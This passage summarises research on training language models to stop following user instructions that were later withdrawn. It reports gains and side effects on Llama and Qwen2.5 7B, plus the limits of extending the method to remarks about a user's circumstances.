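Most of the improvement from DPO also undid damage from the SFT stages. Compared with the original model, the final version followed withdrawn rules 3.6 percentage points less often. When the researchers repeated the whole process on Llama, the difference was slightly smaller and could have been due to chance. On Qwen2.5 7B it was larger, at 8.6 points. Each repeat increased the share of error-free conversations by 19 points.

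A correct record helps less if it also lists withdrawn rules. When the researchers gave the untrained model a list of active rules, followed by the withdrawn ones under a heading that marked them as rules not to follow, it followed 38% of the withdrawn rules. A memory feature that notes "the user no longer has two gas rings" might therefore do more harm than one that lists only the working ring, at least with a model of this size. The newer models in the earlier tests rarely returned to a withdrawn rule, so they may have less to gain from this training.

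The training also made the model worse at following other instructions. Its score on a standard test of single requests fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. In conversations where rules are added but never withdrawn, accuracy at the third turn fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the weights of the original and trained models recovered most of the loss on single requests and all of it at the third turn. It also raised the share of error-free conversations to 41.3%, but the averaged model followed withdrawn rules about as often as the original did. Varshney and Yadav suggest mixing general instructions into the training data, but they haven't tried it.

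The method would be harder to extend to remarks about a user's life. A program can easily check whether an answer is in capitals, but not whether it fits the remark "I have no oven", which rules out some recipes, allows others and is irrelevant to how long rice keeps. A judge model could label such answers, but it would have to be instructed to prefer a suitable recipe even if the recipe never mentions the oven. The preference pairs would also need to include questions like the one about rice, where the better answer ignores the remark.
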